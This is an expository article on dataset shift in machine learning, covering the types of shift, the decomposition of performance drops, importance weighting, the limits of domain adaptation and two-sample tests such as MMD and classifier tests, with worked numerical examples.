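# Detecting, characterizing and decomposing dataset shift in real data

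## What dataset shift is and how it can be divided

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Standard training and testing assume that both come from the same probability distribution, and the accuracy developers measure before release carries over to new cases only as long as that assumption holds. It often fails, for example when hospitals buy new scanners, diseases spread, or spammers change their wording. Research on dataset shift covers how to detect such a change, describe it, and determine which part of it reduced the model's accuracy.

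Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a typical case in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. In August, a developer trains a model to recognize pneumonia on the previous year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the model flags roughly 0.1% of new patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have. The developer now needs to know whether the model is still accurate and what the real rate of pneumonia is. The X-rays in the developer's past sample are labelled with doctors' diagnoses, but those from the last week are not. Labels from the period of use commonly arrive late or never, as Tasche (2022) notes in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*.

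The source, P, is the distribution the labelled sample was drawn from. The target, Q, is the distribution of the data the model is used on. A batch is a set of target examples examined together.

### Two ways to write the same distribution

Let x stand for the inputs (the X-ray) and y for the label (pneumonia or not). The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

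p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes which X-rays occur and how often, and p(y|x) is the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray. Similarly, p(y) gives the shares of patients with and without pneumonia, and p(x|y) describes what X-rays look like in each group. The letter q denotes the same quantities in the target. In the broadest sense, dataset shift means that q(x, y) differs from p(x, y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) recommended this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, when the field had half a dozen names for the idea.

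In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. (Statisticians call inputs "covariates".) Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk associated with a given habit.

Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays fixed. For example, an outbreak of pneumonia raises the share of patients with the disease without changing how it looks on an X-ray. Label shift is also known as prevalence shift in medicine and as prior probability shift in older work.

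Y|X shift, also called concept shift or concept drift, means that p(y|x) changes, so the same input now goes with a different label, or with the same label at a different probability. For example, doctors may revise the criteria for a diagnosis. Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definition also requires p(x) to stay fixed, at least where the inputs cause the label, while a recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), requires only that p(y|x) change. The wider definition suits real data better because it still applies when p(x) changes too.

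A mixed shift does not fit the assumptions of any single type of shift. An example is the arrival of new scanners together with a change in the disease rate. The scanners alter p(x|y), which rules out label shift, and the combination generally alters p(y|x), which rules out covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors of the joint distribution change, because they considered them rarer than the others and too hard to solve. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead assume that real shifts combine changes in the inputs with changes in p(y|x), and later studies have examined this in real datasets. Some mixed shifts have a simple structure. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses those in which the ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) is a function of x times a function of y, and shows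 that each amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) defines subpopulation shift as a change in the proportions of groups, such as rural and urban patients, while the joint distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays fixed. This is label shift if the groups are the classes themselves, and covariate shift if the inputs determine the group. It can be a mixed shift if the model is not given each person's group.

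### Why the types overlap

These definitions overlap, because a change in one factorization nearly always shows up in the other. A toy version of the pneumonia model, with invented numbers, illustrates this. Its only input is whether the X-ray shows a shadow, and it predicts pneumonia whenever it does. Of 1,000 source patients, 200 have pneumonia. A shadow appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, so 180 + 80 = 260 patients have a shadow, and 69% of them have pneumonia.

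Now an outbreak raises the number of ill patients to 500 in 1,000, and the disease looks just as it did. This is label shift by definition. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of pneumonia for each kind of X-ray:

q(y|x) = q(y) p(x|y) / q(x), where q(x) is the sum of q(y) p(x|y) over all classes

For a patient with a shadow, the probability of pneumonia is now 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 90%, up from 69%. The outbreak raised the ratio of ill to healthy patients from one to four to one to one, so the odds of pneumonia are four times higher for every patient, whatever the X-ray shows. The distribution of inputs has also changed, since half the patients now have a shadow instead of 26%. The outbreak therefore changed only one factor in p(y) p(x|y), but both factors in p(x) p(y|x).

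There are two exceptions. With two classes, p(x) can stay the same when class proportions change only if both classes have the same distribution of inputs. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that no model could have learned such a task. The second exception is that p(y|x) stays the same when the input completely determines the label, because changing the class proportions leaves probabilities of zero and one unchanged. González and colleagues give the example of two classes whose inputs lie in separate intervals. If the class proportions change, the result meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. To remove the ambiguity, they add the condition that p(x|y) must change under covariate shift.

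Covariate shift can likewise change p(y). After the smoking ban, fewer people develop lung cancer, so p(y) falls, even though the risk for people with given smoking habits is the same as before. A change in the disease rate therefore doesn't prove that label shift has occurred.

The types differ in what they assume stays fixed, and a batch without labels provides little evidence about which assumption is right. Suppose the hospital knows only that 500 of 1,000 target patients have a shadow. The outbreak would explain that number. So would a covariate shift, in which clinics refer more patients because an earlier X-ray showed a shadow, but patients with a shadow are as likely to be ill as before. A mixed shift would also explain it, if new scanners produce spurious shadows in healthy lungs while the number of ill patients rises to 300.

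| Per 1,000 patients | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift | Target under mixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a shadow | 260 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 500 | 360 | 300 |
| Share ill among those with a shadow | 69% | 90% | 69% | 54% |
| Share ill among those without | 2.7% | 10% | 2.7% | 6% |
| Share with a shadow among the ill | 90% | 90% | 96% | 90% |
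| Share with a shadow among the healthy | 10% | 10% | 24% | 33% |
| Wrong predictions | 100 | 100 | 167 | 260 |

The estimated number of ill patients ranges from 300 to 500, and the inputs alone give no reason to prefer one column to another. Tasche (2023) states in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that, in general, target distributions that agree on the inputs cannot be told apart without labels, however large the batch. Unlabelled data can rule out label shift but cannot confirm it. Here, a batch in which 95% of patients had a shadow would rule it out, because even among ill patients only 90% have one. Covariate shift is harder to rule out, because it can produce any mix of inputs that the source sample covers.

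The choice between types of shift therefore has to rest on knowledge of where the data come from. Lipton and colleagues favour label shift for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, while Storkey's smoking example fits covariate shift because smoking habits come before the cancer. The choice determines which correction to use. Covariate shift can be corrected by reweighting the inputs and label shift by adjusting the class proportions, but a change in p(y|x) itself usually requires new labels.

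The type of shift also depends on which inputs are recorded. Suppose a cancer model uses a patient's age but not whether the patient smokes. If smoking declines within every age group, the probability of cancer at a given age falls. This is a Y|X shift for the model, but it would be a covariate shift if smoking were also recorded. Tasche proved in 2022 that a reduced set of inputs is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift only if it keeps all the information the full set has about the label. Label shift remains label shift when the inputs are reduced. If X-rays of ill patients keep the same distribution, so does anything computed from them, including the model's prediction.

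### Loss, performance drop and conditional risk

A large shift may not harm a model's predictions. Measuring the harm requires a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is given the true label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average loss over a distribution, which in this case is the error rate. The performance drop is the expected loss under Q minus the expected loss under P. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland, a performance drop of nine percentage points.

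Conditional risk is the expected loss at a given input. It is R_P(x) in the source and R_Q(x) in the target. For the toy model, R_P is 2.7% at "no shadow" and 31% at "shadow", because 31% of the source patients with a shadow are healthy. The overall expected loss is the average of the conditional risk over all inputs, so it can rise because inputs on which the model was already weak become more common, or because the model gets worse on inputs of the same kind.

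The three explanations in the table affect the error rate differently. It rises from 10% to about 17% under covariate shift and to 26% under the mixed shift. Under label shift it stays at 10%, because the model misses 50 ill patients instead of 20 but raises 50 false alarms instead of 80. These changes cancel because the model in this example happens to be equally accurate on both classes, but they show that the inputs can change drastically without a drop in performance.

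### Detecting, characterizing and decomposing

Detecting shift means deciding whether the source sample and the batch come from different distributions. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the analyst uses a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. The analyst fixes a significance level in advance, often 5%, and declares a shift when the p-value is at or below it. This level is the rate of false alarms the analyst will accept. A hospital that tests a fresh batch every week at 5% should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing ever changes. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference that exists, and it grows with the size of the samples and of the difference. With enough X-rays, even a trivial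 change will produce a small p-value, so a small p-value does not show that a shift is large.

A test for changes in the inputs needs no target labels, but it cannot detect a change confined to p(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. If every cat were relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the pictures would be the same as before, so no test on the pictures alone could detect the change.

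Characterizing a shift means identifying which inputs and which factor of the joint distribution changed, and in which groups of patients. Webb, Lee and colleagues separated this task from detection in 2018, when they set out to describe a change in detail instead of just flagging it. Unlabelled batches are enough to describe how p(x) changed, but any statement about p(y), p(x|y) or p(y|x) requires target labels or a substitute assumption such as label shift.

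Decomposition divides a performance drop among the changes that produced it. For the toy model, one can first apply the source's conditional risks to the target's inputs. With 500 patients at 31% and 500 at 2.7%, the error rate is 16.7%, so the change in inputs accounts for 6.7 points in all three explanations. The change in p(y|x) accounts for the rest, which is zero under covariate shift, 9.3 points under the mixed shift, and minus 6.7 points under label shift, where it exactly offsets the harm from the inputs. This division depends on the order of the steps. If p(y|x) changes first and the inputs second, both parts are zero under label shift. Every decomposition method has to resolve this ambiguity in some way.

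With this order of decomposition, the part of the drop due to the inputs can be computed without target labels, provided the source sample covers the inputs that occur in the target. The Y|X part requires target labels because R_Q(x) is an average over them. Cai and colleagues therefore assume a labelled target sample that is large enough to evaluate the model but too small to train a new one.

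## Early decompositions and the naming of shift types, 1955 to 2012

Demographers had to divide a change among its causes long before machine-learning models were in use. A country's death rate can rise because people of every age die more often, or because the population has grown older. In 1955 the American sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a formal procedure for separating these two causes. It splits the difference between two overall rates into a composition effect, which comes from changes in the sizes of the groups, and a rate effect, from changes in the rates within them.

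### Composition and rate effects

The same arithmetic applies to a model's errors. Suppose 80% of patients in the source are young, and the model is wrong for 5% of young patients and 20% of old patients. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8%. In the target, half the patients are young, and the model is wrong for 10% of young patients and 30% of old patients. Its overall error rate there is 20%, a performance drop of 12 percentage points.

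One way to divide the drop is to change the population first and keep the source's error rates. The overall error rate becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5%, so composition accounts for 4.5 points and rates for the other 7.5. Changing the error rates first and keeping the source's population gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14%, so rates account for 6 points and composition for the other 6.

The two answers differ by 1.5 points because of an interaction. The share of old patients grew by 30 points, and the error rate rose more for the old (by 10 points) than for the young (by 5). Together these changes add 0.3 × (10 − 5) = 1.5 points that neither would produce alone, and the decomposition assigns those points to whichever change it makes second. If the error rate had risen by the same number of points in both groups, the interaction would be zero and the order would not matter. If it had risen more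 for the young, the interaction would be negative.

| Method | Composition | Rates | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition first | 4.5 | 7.5 | none | 12 |
| Rates first | 6 | 6 | none | 12 |
| Interaction kept separate | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Average of both orders | 5.25 | 6.75 | none | 12 |

Kitagawa multiplied each change in group size by the average of the two rates, and each change in rate by the average of the two group sizes. For a single set of groups, this gives the same result as changing sizes first, then changing rates first, and averaging the two decompositions. Prithwis Das Gupta later extended the symmetric treatment to several factors. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* also reports no separate interaction effects, to make the results easier to interpret. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, since nothing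 in the data favours an equal split.

The manual also warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race may help predict whether a person is poor but explain little of the change in poverty between two years if the population's racial composition hardly changed. In the example, age strongly predicts the model's errors, but its composition effect would be zero if the age mix had stayed at 80/20.

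A rate effect also depends on how finely the analyst divides the groups. Suppose the model is wrong for 15% of patients aged 65 to 79 and 45% of those aged 80 or over, in both source and target. If the share of old patients who are 80 or over grows from one sixth to one half, the error rate for old patients as a whole rises from 20% to 30%. This rise looks like a rate effect when the analyst treats old patients as one group, but it comes entirely from the change in composition within that group.

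Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, two economists working independently, applied the same idea to wage gaps in 1973. They replaced the table of groups with a regression for each population, which allowed them to handle many characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as years of experience. With average characteristics x̄ and regression coefficients β for groups A and B, the gap in average wages is

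(x̄_A − x̄_B) β_A + x̄_B (β_A − β_B)

The first term is the part of the gap due to different characteristics, and the second is the part due to different pay for the same characteristics. For example, suppose men average 14 years of schooling and earn 2 dollars an hour plus 2 dollars for each year of schooling, while women average 12 years and earn 2 dollars plus 1.50 for each year. Men then average 30 dollars an hour and women 20. Schooling explains 4 dollars of the gap if the analyst values the two extra years at the men's rate, but only 3 at the women's rate.

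Economists often call the second term "unexplained". It can reflect discrimination, but it also includes the effect of any relevant characteristic missing from the regression. Similarly, an unrecorded input can produce a Y|X shift.

### Two weights for two assumptions

Machine-learning researchers initially wanted to correct for a shift more than to explain it. Their main tool was the importance weight, which makes source examples stand in for target examples. Multiplying each source example's loss by q(x, y)/p(x, y) and averaging gives the expected loss in the target, provided the source covers everything that occurs there. The two factorizations of the joint distribution give two ways to write this weight:

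q(x, y)/p(x, y) = [q(x)/p(x)] × [q(y|x)/p(y|x)] = [q(y)/p(y)] × [q(x|y)/p(x|y)]

Under covariate shift, q(y|x) equals p(y|x), so the importance weight q(x, y)/p(x, y) reduces to q(x)/p(x), which can be estimated without target labels. Under label shift, q(x|y) equals p(x|y), so the weight reduces to q(y)/p(y). Either reduced weight is wrong if the conditional distribution it assumes is fixed has changed.

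In the age example, the weights q(x)/p(x) are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for young patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for old ones. The weighted source error is 12.5%, the same result as changing composition first. The true target error is 20%, and the 7.5-point difference is the rate effect. Weighting by inputs therefore reproduces the composition step of Kitagawa's calculation but omits the rate effect.

In the toy pneumonia model, half the target patients have a shadow on their X-ray under all three explanations, so the input weights are the same for each. The class weights use the true number of ill patients under each explanation, which an analyst would not normally know.

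| Wrong predictions per 1,000 target patients | Label shift | Covariate shift | Mixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 167 | 260 |
| Estimate with q(x)/p(x) | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| Estimate with q(y)/p(y) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000 and proposed weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of target to source density, so that examples from regions more common in the target count for more. With ample data, this improves a model only if it is too simple to represent the true relation between inputs and labels. Tian (2024) derives this in *Lecture 3* from the fact that the true p(y|x) has the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so a model that can represent it fits best by matching it, whatever the distribution of inputs.

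Weighting can help when the model has the wrong form, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Suppose the outcome is the square of the input, and the source inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best unweighted line predicts 5 and 8 at inputs 2 and 3, where the true outcomes are 4 and 9. If the target contains only inputs 2 and 3, weighting the source data to match it gives inputs 0 and 1 zero weight, and the new line is exact at 2 and 3. It is wrong by 6 at input 0, which does not occur in the target.

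In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Storkey considered the benefit of weighting computational rather than fundamental. Weighting lets a simple model specialize in one region, but a flexible enough model could fit every region without weights. Weighting also makes estimates noisier. In the age example, the 20 old patients in every 100 carry half the total weight, and by the usual formula for effective sample size, the 100 weighted patients are equivalent to about 64 unweighted ones.

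In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker addressed changes in class proportions in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. In a case-control study, for example, researchers recruit people with and without a disease in proportions that differ from the general population's. A classifier trained on that sample outputs probabilities based on the wrong disease rate. An analyst who knows the new rate can correct them without retraining by multiplying each class's probability by q(y)/p(y), the ratio of its new proportion to its training proportion, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

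If the new rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it by repeating two steps. They average the classifier's probabilities over the batch to estimate the class proportions, then use that estimate to correct the probabilities. For the toy batch, the estimated share of ill patients starts at 36%, then rises to 45%, 48% and 49%, approaching 50%. The initial 36% would be correct under covariate shift, and 50% under label shift. Repeating the steps does not help determine which shift applies, because the procedure assumes label shift from the start. Later methods estimate class proportions from a classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for another.

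### Naming shifts by their causes

Storkey classified shifts in 2009 by how they arise, with a causal diagram for each. Besides covariate shift and prior probability shift, his list had four types:

- Sample selection bias occurs when a case's chance of entering the source sample depends on its label. A survey at a train station, for example, reaches more leisure travellers than busy commuters. The economist James Heckman had proposed a correction for such bias in the 1970s. If selection depends only on the inputs, the result is covariate shift.
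- Imbalanced data is a shift that developers create on purpose when they discard examples of a common class to save computation. It is a label shift of known size.
- Domain shift is a change in measurement, as when a camera moves from a well-lit place to a dark one.
- Source component shift occurs when data come from several origins whose proportions change, such as products from different factories.

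Source component shift usually changes both p(x) and p(y|x), and Storkey thought it might be the most common type. He supported this with examples but did not count how often it occurs in real datasets. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such shifts were rare. Their 2012 taxonomy had categories for covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift, and a fourth for all other shifts. If age is the model's only input, the age example belongs in the fourth category, because both the population and the error rates changed.

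Tasche suggested in 2022 that research concentrated on covariate shift and label shift because they are mathematically tractable. Each definition fully specifies the target distribution once the new p(x) or p(y) is known, whereas few general statements are possible about the other categories. The amount of research on these two types is therefore weak evidence of how often they occur.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

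In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) gave a reason to expect one type of shift or the other in a given problem. They assumed that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

In causal prediction, the model predicts an effect from its cause, as when it uses a genomic sequence to predict how cells splice genetic material. The splicing mechanism may be stable across species even though the sequences differ, which makes covariate shift plausible. In anticausal prediction, the model infers a cause from its effect. In digit recognition, for instance, a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image that the model classifies. The mechanism here is p(x|y), so a change in how often people write each digit would be a label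 shift. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalled that the group began by connecting causality with covariate shift, then noticed that many classifiers predict causes from effects.

The theory also led to a prediction about semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to the labelled ones. In causal prediction, p(x) should contain no information about p(y|x), so extra inputs should not help, though they might in anticausal prediction. Schölkopf and colleagues tested this by sorting datasets from three published comparisons by causal direction. In the regression comparison, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) but gave little improvement on nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

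These results fit the prediction, but the evidence is limited. The first p-value is the smallest that a two-sided version of this test can produce with seven datasets, and a high p-value on nine datasets does not show that the effect is absent. One classification comparison included only one causal dataset and the other only three, and the sorting was subjective. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results for language tasks.

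Causal direction is therefore a reason to favour one assumption, but it does not guarantee that the assumption holds. The argument assumes that the input and the label have no hidden common causes, and two things that change independently can still change at the same time. Disease prevalence is the standard example of label shift, but Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that during the COVID-19 epidemic the share of positive cases changed together with treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself.

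### Why adaptation needs an assumption

The best argument for assuming a single type of shift despite these doubts is that adapting a model with unlabelled data is impossible in general without some assumption. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples and must find a classifier with low target error. The proofs construct two possible targets with the same inputs but opposite labels, so the learner sees identical data in both cases. The errors of any classifier on the two targets add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

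Covariate shift alone does not guarantee that a classifier trained on source data will work on the target. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, source and target inputs alternate along a line at tiny intervals, so the two sets look almost the same over any stretch of the line. Every source input has label 0 and every target input has label 1. This satisfies the definition of covariate shift because no input occurs in both distributions, yet a classifier that is perfect on the source can be wrong on nearly every target example. They proved that covariate shift is still insufficient if the input distributions are also similar in this sense, or if instead one classifier does well on both source and target.

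They also showed how much importance weighting depends on its assumption. In a version of their example with specific numbers, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The model predicts 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it, and training sets only the cutoff. Without weights, the best cutoff is 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every target input. With weights q(x)/p(x), only source inputs between 0.9 and 1 count, so the best cutoff is 1 and the model predicts 1 for every target input.

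The learner's data are identical whether p(y|x) has stayed the same or the labels in that last tenth have flipped. Weighting reduces the target error from 100% to zero in the first case and raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) emphasizes that well-chosen assumptions make guarantees possible. Garg and colleagues note that covariate shift and label shift each make adaptation a well-posed problem when the source covers the inputs that occur in the target. For covariate shift, Ben-David (2012) shows in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that if every input is at least C times as probable in the source as in the target, the target error is at most the source error divided by C. For the toy pneumonia model, C is 260/500 = 0.52, which limits the target error to 10%/0.52, or about 19%. The actual error is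 17% under covariate shift. Under the mixed shift it is 26%, which exceeds the limit because p(y|x) has changed.

Even with such assumptions, the amount of data required can be impractical. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that in the worst case the total sample must grow with the number of possible inputs, even when C is at least one half and a simple classifier is perfect on the target. By their lower bound, guaranteeing at most 10% error with 90% confidence could require more than 10^60 examples for black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels. Real problems may be far easier. According to Ben-David, it helps if the boundaries between classes mostly pass through regions with few examples.

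The impossibility result shows that an analyst without target labels needs some assumption, but it gives no reason to believe that covariate shift or label shift holds for a particular batch. It does not apply once target labels are available. Storkey argued that in most applications it would be negligent not to check a model in its actual environment before release, and that even a few target labels are very informative about a shift. In the cutoff example, a single labelled target point would show whether the labels had flipped.

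## Two-sample tests for high-dimensional data, from 2006

Statisticians have had suitable two-sample tests for a single variable, such as age, since the 1930s. A chest X-ray, however, has thousands of pixels, and a change may affect only how they vary together. Research on kernel tests, which began in 2006, and later research on classifiers produced the main tests for such data.

### Testing one variable at a time

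The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of one variable. For every value, the analyst computes the share of each sample at or below it, and the KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of source patients are 50 or younger but only 25% of target patients are, the gap at age 50 is 0.15. At the 5% level, a largest gap of 0.15 is significant with 1,000 patients in each sample, where the threshold is about 0.06, but not with 100, where it is about 0.19.

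Data with many variables require many KS tests, which makes a false alarm more likely. With 100 independent variables, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4% even if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the analyst declares a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/100 = 0.0005. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) chose this correction because it works however the variables depend on one another. The correction also makes the test conservative. With 1,000 patients in each sample, it raises the gap needed for significance from 0.06 to 0.09.

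Testing each variable separately, with any correction, cannot detect a shift that changes only the relation between variables. Suppose half the source patients are young with low blood pressure and half are old with high blood pressure. In the target, the young patients have high blood pressure and the old ones low. No target patient has the same combination of age and blood pressure as any source patient, yet in both samples half the patients are old and half have high blood pressure.

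In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) compared tests on artificial data streams in which only p(y|x) changes, treating the label as one of the columns. In two of the five families of streams, per-column KS tests with a Bonferroni correction missed every change, while tests that used all columns together detected every one. The Bonferroni correction is conservative, which may explain part of that failure.

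### Maximum mean discrepancy

In 2006, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues proposed a test that compares whole examples instead of single variables, and they developed its theory further in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). The test requires a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two examples are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ.

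Every kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(x), possibly infinitely long, such that k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). Averaging the features over the source gives a point μ_P, and averaging them over the target gives μ_Q. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between these two points. Expanding its square leaves only average similarities:

MMD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ = E k(x, x′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(x, z)

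Here x and x′ are independent draws from the source, and z and z′ are independent draws from the target. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. In the blood pressure example, let the similarity be 1 for two patients who agree on both variables and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 1/2 within the source, 1/2 within the target and 0 between them, so MMD² is 1.

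With some kernels, MMD can be zero even when two distributions differ. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how often extreme values occur. With a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

To estimate MMD² from m source examples and n target examples, the analyst replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

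Estimate = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(z_i, z_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j)

The first two sums leave out each example's similarity to itself, which is always as high as possible and would bias the estimate upwards. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but it can fall slightly below zero when the distributions are equal or close.

For example, suppose three source images have brightness 0, 1 and 2, three target images have brightness 4, 5 and 6, and similarity halves with each unit of distance. The average similarity is 0.417 within each sample and 0.085 between them, so the estimate is 0.417 + 0.417 − 2 × 0.085 = 0.66.

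### The permutation test

Whether 0.66 is large depends on how much the estimate varies when nothing has changed. Gretton and colleagues derived thresholds that are valid for any pair of distributions, but these are so cautious that they miss many real differences. Their more sensitive test estimates the threshold from the data, and one way to do so is to resample the pooled examples. The usual version is a permutation test:

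1. Compute the MMD estimate for the actual source sample and batch.
2. Pool all the examples and shuffle them.
3. Call the first m examples "source" and the rest "target", and compute the estimate again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose estimate is at least as large as the actual one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

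If both samples come from the same distribution, the labels "source" and "target" are arbitrary, so the actual estimate should look like any of the shuffled ones. Adding 1 counts the actual arrangement among the possibilities and prevents a p-value of zero. The six images can be divided into a source group and a target group of three each in 20 ways. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give 0.66, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Three images per sample can therefore never give a significant result at 5%, however different the samples are. With four per sample, there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2.9%.

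The permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size, as long as the examples are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Several X-rays of the same patient would violate this condition. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 contain about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 contain about 20 billion. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) describes a common way to reduce the computation by calculating all the similarities once and reshuffling only the labels. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test*, avoid shuffling by splitting the data, with a slight loss of power.

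No two-sample test can guarantee good power at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this with a construction that works for any test. Suppose the target is a fixed set of 10,000 X-rays drawn from the source, and each X-ray in a target batch is picked uniformly from that set, with replacement. The two distributions differ, but about 61% of the time a batch of 100 from the target contains no repeats and is indistinguishable from a new source sample.

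### Loss of power in high dimensions

Early experiments suggested that MMD tests worked well even with very many variables. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, attributed this impression partly to the design of the simulations. In one experiment, Gretton and colleagues had shifted the mean of every variable, so each added variable provided new evidence of a difference and made the problem easier.

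Reddi and colleagues proposed a fairer comparison, in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence stays constant as the number of variables grows. This divergence measures how much evidence an example provides, on average, for telling two distributions apart. For two normal distributions, it stays constant if the mean of one variable shifts and the added variables are irrelevant. Under this condition, the MMD test lost power as they added variables, at every bandwidth they tried.

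The irrelevant variables add distance between every pair of examples, so a pair from different samples looks almost as similar as a pair from the same sample. A common rule, the median heuristic, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between examples. With this rule and a shift of one standard deviation in one variable, their approximation gives an MMD² of about 0.03 for 10 variables and 0.0004 for 1,000. If the bandwidth is much too small, MMD² shrinks exponentially. The median heuristic gave the best power in this case, but larger bandwidths did better for the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

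Gretton and colleagues had proved that the error in estimating MMD does not grow with the number of variables. The test can still lose power as variables are added, because the MMD itself shrinks while the error stays the same size. The problem is therefore to find the few aspects of the data that differ. One approach is to test the outputs of an already trained model, which are far fewer than the pixels of an image. Another is to train a model specifically to find the difference.

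### A classifier as a test

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell source examples from target examples. According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), the idea of measuring the difference between distributions by how well one can separate them dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Jerome Friedman proposed using a binary classifier for this in the early 2000s. Lopez-Paz and Oquab analysed the method for modern classifiers, such as neural networks, in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016).

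The analyst takes equally many source and target examples, labels them 0 and 1, shuffles them, and sets some aside. The analyst then trains a classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on the held-out examples. If the distributions are the same, each held-out prediction is correct with probability 1/2, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution. With n held-out examples, the accuracy then has mean 1/2 and standard error √(1/(4n)). Accuracy on the training examples would not be a valid substitute, because a flexible classifier can memorize them.

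Suppose the held-out accuracy is 58%. With 200 held-out examples, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so 58% is about 2.3 standard errors above chance and is significant at the 5% level. With 50 examples, the standard error is 7.1 points, so the same accuracy is only 1.1 standard errors above chance and is not significant. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for power gives a classifier with a true accuracy of 58% about a 73% chance of a significant result with 200 held-out examples and a 30% chance with 50. A 90% chance requires about 330. Holding out more examples makes the measurement of accuracy more precise but leaves fewer for training, which tends to make the classifier less accurate.

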